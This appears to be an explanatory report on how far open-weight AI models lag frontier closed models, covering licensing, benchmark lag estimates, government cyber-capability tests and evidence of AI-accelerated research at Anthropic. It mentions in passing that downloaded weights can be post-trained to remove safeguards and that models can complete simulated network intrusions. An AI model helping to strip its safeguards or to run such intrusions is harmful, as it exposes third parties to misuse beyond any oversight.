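# Frontier labs and open-source developers in the race to advanced AI

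## Who is in the race, and what counts as getting there first?

Frontier labs are the companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) models are at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. As of December 2026 they are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, and they keep their most capable models closed. Open developers, most of the strong ones Chinese, publish the files that make up their best or nearly best model, so anyone can download it. The best of these open models are within a few months of the leaders.

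People speak of a race because many of these companies have roughly the same goal. They call it artificial general intelligence (AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people) or superintelligence (AI that does it much better). Some also expect whoever gets there first to gain a lasting advantage. But people don't agree on what counts as getting there, and who is ahead depends a good deal on the definition.

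### Weights, training and what a developer can open

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts them at the centre of the debate about openness. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*.

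The weights start out random, and training sets them. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token. So a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³), or roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which few organisations can pay for.

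Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after pre-training. The developer typically trains the model on examples of good answers, then sets it tasks and reinforces whatever earns a high grade. This turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, finishes a programming job or declines to help with a crime. Post-training can also add a lot of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest downloadable model in early December 2026, is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It scored 61.2% on the company's internal test of long coding jobs, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3.

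A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service, or not at all. The weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse them, or switch the model off.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The new owner can also post-train it further, and that includes training away its safeguards. As Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can recall the weights once they are out. (Running them still takes serious hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model that runs "on your desktop", where the desktop in question holds two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.)

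*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-source model as one released with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that others can rebuild it and study how it came to behave as it does. Nathan Lambert, who helped build one such family of models, adds that openness is a spectrum and gives the example of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

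In everyday speech, "open source" covers any model that can be downloaded, but almost none of these models meet the stricter definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Other writers go by the licence alone. RedMonk (2026) counts a model as "fully open" if it carries an approved open-source licence such as MIT or Apache. DeepSeek's models carry the MIT licence, so they are fully open by RedMonk's definition but only open-weight by Lambert's.

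Many open-weight models don't pass the licence test either. Under Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open, companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and products must display the words "Built with Muse". In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

### The developers

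| Developer | Country | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | none |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 series | gpt-oss |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 | Gemma 4 |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full | Muse Spark Open |
| Amazon | US | Nova | Ergo |
| Moonshot AI | China | | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai (also Zhipu) | China | | GLM-5.3 |
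| DeepSeek | China | | DeepSeek-R1, V4 series |
| Alibaba | China | some Qwen models | most Qwen models |

About half the companies in the table appear in both columns, so it is more accurate to label a release open or closed as of a given date than to label a company. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta published that model's weights within days of unveiling Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it wants to keep proprietary. A single model's status can also change. Meta first sold Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model and later opened it, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. Even Moonshot's models are closed for their first week or two, available only through the company's own service until it releases the weights.

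The phrase "open-source developers" also suggests volunteers, and at the top of the field there are hardly any. Alibaba is one of China's largest internet companies, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot sells subscriptions, and had to stop taking new ones three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had outrun its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Their models are also the ones people use. Mozilla looked at August 2026 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Eight of the ten models with the most traffic were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. (OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so this says little about the public at large.)

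Academics, non-profits and volunteers also build models, and theirs are often the ones that deserve the name open source. Lambert's list includes Pythia from the research collective EleutherAI, OLMo from the non-profit Ai2, and BLOOM, which came from a large community training run in 2022. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its weights, data and training code. These projects matter a great deal to researchers who want to know how training works. None of them is among the seven open-weight models that Amazon compared with its own release in December 2026, and none is a plausible candidate to reach advanced AI first.

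### From GPT-2 to Ergo

OpenAI set off the argument about open release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version, citing the danger of misuse. It put out larger versions in stages and released the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November. It published no other open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025, a gap GeekWire put at more than five years.

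Meta took over the role, partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In July Meta itself published Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes the largest Llama 2 model as the first open model to approach the frontier.

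The centre of open-weight development then moved to China. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, months after OpenAI had introduced that approach. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, all four entries for 2023 come from Meta and the French company Mistral. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine are Chinese, and the exception is gpt-oss. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that Kimi K3 came out in mid-July 2026 and its weights followed on July 27.

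American developers released strong open-weight models again in the autumn. Meta published Muse Spark Open on October 15, and the start-up Reflection introduced its first model, Beam, the same week. Without those two, by Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta's claim to the most capable American open-weight model lasted until December 1, when Amazon published Ergo. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and is Amazon's first open-weight model developed in-house, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

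### Where the finish line might be

Benchmark scores are the easiest way to observe who is first. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier.

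Which model leads depends on the benchmark and can depend on who runs it. When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo, it published a comparison of thirteen models on twelve tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came top on DeepSWE, a public coding test, with 77.9% against 75.2% for Fable 5.2. On a set of very long tasks that Amazon keeps private, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 13.1%. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 90.8 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second. Fable 5.2, the overall leader on Raschka's index, finished behind six of the eight open-weight models, counting Ergo itself. Amazon ran many of these tests itself and had a product to promote, though most of the top places went to its rivals. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon measured 63.3%, a difference nearly as big as Kimi's lead on DeepSWE.

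Public release is an ambiguous finish line because one model can have two release dates. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on October 23 and released the weights on November 4. The earlier date matters most to a company that wants to buy the best AI available, while the later date probably matters more to someone worried about criminal misuse, since from then on the developer can neither monitor the model's use nor withdraw it. If the race is to release the weights of the most capable model, Moonshot was ahead in early December and Anthropic was not competing.

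Developers also have models that they haven't released. Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The public ranking therefore partly reflects how quickly companies release their models. A lab that spends three months testing a finished model will look slower than a rival that releases one after three weeks, even if the first lab finished its model earlier. Open developers also hold models back. By the time Meta published Muse Spark Open, it was already selling a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, as well as Muse Wonder. Outsiders mostly can't tell who has the best internal model on a given day.

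A lab's internal model matters most if the finish line is an AI that automates AI research. Such a system would do the work of the lab's research staff. It would think of an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the result and decide what to try next. The lab could put thousands of copies to work on the next model, which would be better at research in turn. If this feedback loop is strong, a lead of a few months could grow, whereas a benchmark lead of that length usually disappears. A lab could start the loop without releasing anything.

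This line is hard to draw, because labs automate research piece by piece and no public test covers the whole job. FrontierML, which Amazon lists under science and machine learning, is probably the closest test in its comparison. Opus 5.5 scored 57.5, Fable 5.2 scored 53.5, and the best open-weight model, again Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 29.6. FrontierML favours the closed labs far more than DeepSWE does, though a test score is weak evidence about who could hand over an entire research programme to AI.

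The most demanding standard is an AI that surpasses human experts in every field, including its own weakest subject. A developer could lead on nearly all the usual tests and still come second to a rival whose model had fewer gaps. People would also argue about which skills count, such as whether to include surgery or only reading scans, and they might well agree on the date only long afterwards. A lab that had automated its research would have a good chance of meeting this standard first, since it could set its automated researchers to work on the remaining gaps. It would need enough of a head start and enough computing power to close them before anyone else automated research too.

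## How far behind are the best open models?

On general tests, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in early December 2026. Other estimates from that year range from two to ten months. They differ partly because open models lag less in some subjects than in others, and partly because researchers disagree about which tests to trust and what counts as catching up.

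There are two measures of how far open models are behind closed ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to reach it. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a single date.

### Counting the days

Raschka measured the lag on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from one version to the next. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a closed model with at least as high a score was publicly available to the day the open model's weights came out.

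Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1 and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days. Kimi hadn't got any worse, but no better open-weight model had come out, so the best open score was still one that a closed model had reached on September 1, and that date was now 29 days further back. (Anyone who counts from October 23, when Moonshot first offered the model as a service, gets a lag of 52 days.)

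Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on December 1. Ergo's release did not change the overall lag, because Kimi was already ahead of it. The best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

The lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops, so a graph of it has a sawtooth shape. If an open developer had published a model on December 4 that matched a closed model from October 1, the lag would have fallen overnight from 94 days to 64.

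Lags quoted at release understate the average lag, because the lag is lowest when a new open leader comes out and grows until the next one. Suppose a new open leader appears every 100 days, always 64 days behind at release. The lag then grows from 64 days to 164 before each drop and averages 114 days, nearly twice the figure at release.

The capability gap was 31 points on December 3, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. When a closed lab releases a new best model, the capability gap widens at once, while the lag keeps growing by one day each day.

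Both quantities compare open models with the best closed model, so an open model can be behind that one and still ahead of other closed models. At launch, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

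### Turning many tests into one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models soon solve nearly all of it and their scores cluster just below 100%. Evaluators also rarely run every model on every benchmark, so a simple average across benchmarks would underrate a model tested only on the hard ones.

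Psychologists met the same problem with exams, and their solution is item response theory. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the simplest version. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

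A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. CAISI fits ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) to the whole table of successes and failures. Because the fit estimates difficulty too, the ability estimate for a model that took only hard tests takes their difficulty into account.

CAISI then rescales the result so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. In spring 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored it at 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but the weights are a matter of judgement, and somebody who cared mostly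 about mathematics would have found a much smaller difference.

The research organisation Epoch AI has its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average capability gap of 7 points (0 to 14). The gap closed for a while in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model.

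In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of that year and found an average lag of four months and a capability gap of 8 points (7 to 11). Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The four-month estimate depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025.

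Epoch AI also measures the lag from a later date than Raschka does. For example, a closed model might reach some score on March 1, a clearly better closed model might arrive on May 1, and an open-weight model might match the March score on June 1. Raschka would call that a lag of three months. Epoch AI would count about one month, because it starts from the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. Both figures are valid, since Raschka's is the age of the capability that people can now download and Epoch's is the time since open models were last level with the frontier.

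### Hacking

Governments have focused particularly on cybersecurity, because the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June.

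AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model for hacking even when it was new. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight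 models released between January and September 2025. AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats the longer lag on them as weaker evidence than the results on the short tasks.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on July 16, compared better with American models in front-end coding than in cyber capabilities. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it went straight to the top of Arena's front-end coding ranking, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the test "The Last Ones", while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

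The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Those models gained full control of the target on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. It was still the best open-weight model at hacking that the institutes had tested, and it completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts.

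The next estimates came in the autumn, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that it had announced about five months before, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that both could build complete attacks without human help. This is a looser comparison than one based on equal scores, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

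AISI added Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 8. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, a lag of about five months based on when the weights were released. AISI concluded that the lag of four to seven months had broadly held.

A developer may also deliberately reduce a model's hacking ability before release. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, it wrote that it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced that ability before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Open models can therefore lag further behind on hacking tests than their developers' skill alone would explain.

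### Public and private tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

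The two governments and the Intelligence Index all covered both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated the lags on the index using the same rule as Raschka.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | about 2 months | |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK government, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
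| UK government, cyber ranges | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| US government, hacking | | about 4 months |
| US government, all subjects | about 8 months | about 6 months |

Some of this spread probably comes from training towards public tests. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known benchmark goes up. Either way, the score improves more than the model's general ability. Epoch AI thinks open developers do more of this than closed ones, and gives this as a reason why its four-month estimate may be too low.

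GLM-5.2's scores fit this explanation. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote to measure how well models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had ranked its model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

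A larger comparison covered eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, mostly five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. In the spring of 2026, the lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones, based on about 110 crossings in all. The lag rose and fell at about the same times in both groups, although they had no benchmarks in common.

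The estimate of 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company, so they often test copies of the open models hosted by other firms, and these copies sometimes perform worse than the originals. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and this may have helped a closed model cross some thresholds early.

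Secrecy also can't be the whole explanation, because open models do badly on some public tests too. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32% of CAISI's public collection of hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Both models scored 95% or more on three public sets of competition mathematics, which leaves almost no room for a lag to show. The tests where open models lag most tend to be long and difficult as well as private, and the published results don't separate these causes very well. Open models may also be weaker at reasoning about pictures. On a test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

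### Money, and models that nobody outside has

Evaluators usually give every model the same token allowance, but tokens from open models are cheaper. AISI estimates that a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could run DeepSeek 71 times. The extra attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally and one success is enough, as with Kimi K3's single completed attack, but they don't help when there is a step the model never gets past.

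The saving is also much smaller against a cheap closed model. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Measured by what a user can get for a fixed sum, open models are closer to the frontier than the usual lag estimates suggest, but how much closer depends on which closed model they are compared with.

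Counting unreleased models makes the estimated lag longer, because closed labs sometimes have a model much better than any with a public score. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted cyber defenders. It scored 80.1% on PortBench in CAISI's tests, almost 20 points more than Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship public model until Fable 5 came out in June. Mythos Preview would probably have scored at least 323 on the Progress Index, in which case Ergo's lag was more than seven months rather than just under six.

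How much this adds in general is unknown. Open developers have unreleased models too, though they have less reason to hold back their best one for long. The relevant gap for who reaches advanced AI first is the one between the best models inside each company, and it is probably larger than the public lag.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The strongest evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from the Intelligence Index. yaroslavvb identified the 23 open-weight models that each beat every earlier open model. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The early part of the series is noisy because the index uses tests that are hard for today's models, so it measures the weaker models of 2023 and early 2024 badly.

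The lag in hacking also fell, from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, and it had not clearly fallen further by December.

Other series don't show a clear fall in the lag. On the Progress Index, Raschka found lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and then 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These four lags rise and then fall, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but the later figure is well within the uncertainty of the earlier one, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and then grew until spring 2026.

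R1 shows how the answer depends on the test. By Raschka's count, it matched a closed model from 130 days earlier, which is when OpenAI released o1-preview, in September 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported in 2025 that, 11 months after o1-preview, no open model had yet caught up with its advance on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems for which a model has to write working code.

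The US government's series is short. CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in 2025. That November CAISI reached the same verdict on Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and its July result for GLM-5.2 implies about six. That looks like quick progress, but on the seven tests outside cybersecurity that both models took, their scores were never much more than two points apart. Most of the improvement was in hacking. (CAISI compares China with the United States rather than open models with closed ones. In practice this makes little difference, because the best Chinese models it has tested are open-weight.)

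These series show at most that the lag has mostly stayed between two and ten months since 2024, and that whether it is growing or shrinking depends on the benchmark. AISI found about the same lag in December as in July, but the best downloadable model had become much better at breaking into networks. Someone worried about misuse would care more about that capability than about the distance to the frontier.

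None of the series measures how close a company is to automating its own AI research, where a private lead might matter most. The series also cover only the gaps that open developers have already closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 64 days to match Fable 5.1, but nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for Fable 5.2 until an open-weight model matches its score of 368.

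## Why do open developers stay close without taking the lead?

Open developers stay close to the frontier labs because repeating an advance is cheaper than making it. They rarely take the lead because they can't repeat an advance until somebody has made it, and they have much less computing power to make their own.

### Computing power and money

As far as outsiders can tell, frontier labs train their models with about ten times as much compute as open developers do. Few companies publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it and grades its confidence in each estimate. The last column shows each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

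| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | confident | 141 |
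| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148 |

GPT-5 used 11 to 16 times as much compute as the open-weight models in the table, if the speculative estimate is right. But more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used perhaps eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower.

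Estimates for the newest models are rougher still. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* that Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, but Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it was trained on. If it was trained on 20 to 40 trillion, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 1.3 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be two to four times the compute used for Kimi K2.5, and about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4 more than three years earlier.

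Moonshot also has worse chips. James (2026) reports in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* that the company's disclosures point to export versions of Nvidia's chips and to a second, unnamed supplier. 华尔街见闻 thinks Moonshot has several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but no large installation of the newer systems that link many chips closely together.

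The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Developers first run many smaller experiments to learn which data, designs and training methods work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares what companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released about three months later. The companies include OpenAI and two Chinese open developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

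Followers can use less compute than the leader by learning from its experiments. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute on a new model, 30 on the final run and 70 on experiments, most of which fail. A follower that knows which experiments succeeded can skip most of the 70. But the leader's larger compute budget also lets it run more experiments, which gives it more chances to find the next advance.

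Revenue pays for much of this compute. Better models bring in customers, whose money buys chips for the next model. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 at the time of writing.

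This loop is weaker for open developers. Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so some of the revenue goes to other firms. One of these hosting firms, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Open developers also need their chips for both research and serving customers. When Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3, any chips it moved to serve more customers would have been unavailable for research.

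Even keeping up takes a lot of money. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A follower that buys twice as much computing power as it did a year ago therefore gets a smaller share of the total.

### AI that helps to build AI

A frontier lab can use its unreleased models for research. If these models make its researchers much faster, the lab has an advantage over open developers, who can't use them.

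The most detailed public evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. They didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

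METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Given all this, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

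Including the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well.

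The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident it didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the start of the speed-up in late 2025. AI still couldn't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

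A competing explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up came from training models to reason at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when OpenAI began this training on a large scale. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 and a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, the speed-up happened once and needn't lead to another. If AI is speeding up the research, each better model should speed it up further, and progress should keep getting faster. The public data don't yet cover enough time to show which explanation is right.

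Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so the company at least believes that followers would learn something useful from the redacted evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

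There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of the speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

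Followers can use AI for research too, so the leader's advantage depends on how much more its AI helps. As long as people do a large part of the work, a much better model may make only a small difference. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding. If the leader's AI makes coding eight times as fast, a job that took 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/8, or about 56, and research goes 1.8 times as fast. If the follower's AI makes coding only four times as fast, the job takes 62.5 hours and research goes 1.6 times as fast. The leader's AI makes coding twice as fast as the follower's does, but the leader's research is only about 11% faster. Followers lose this protection if AI can take over the other half of the job as well.

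### Papers, weights and people

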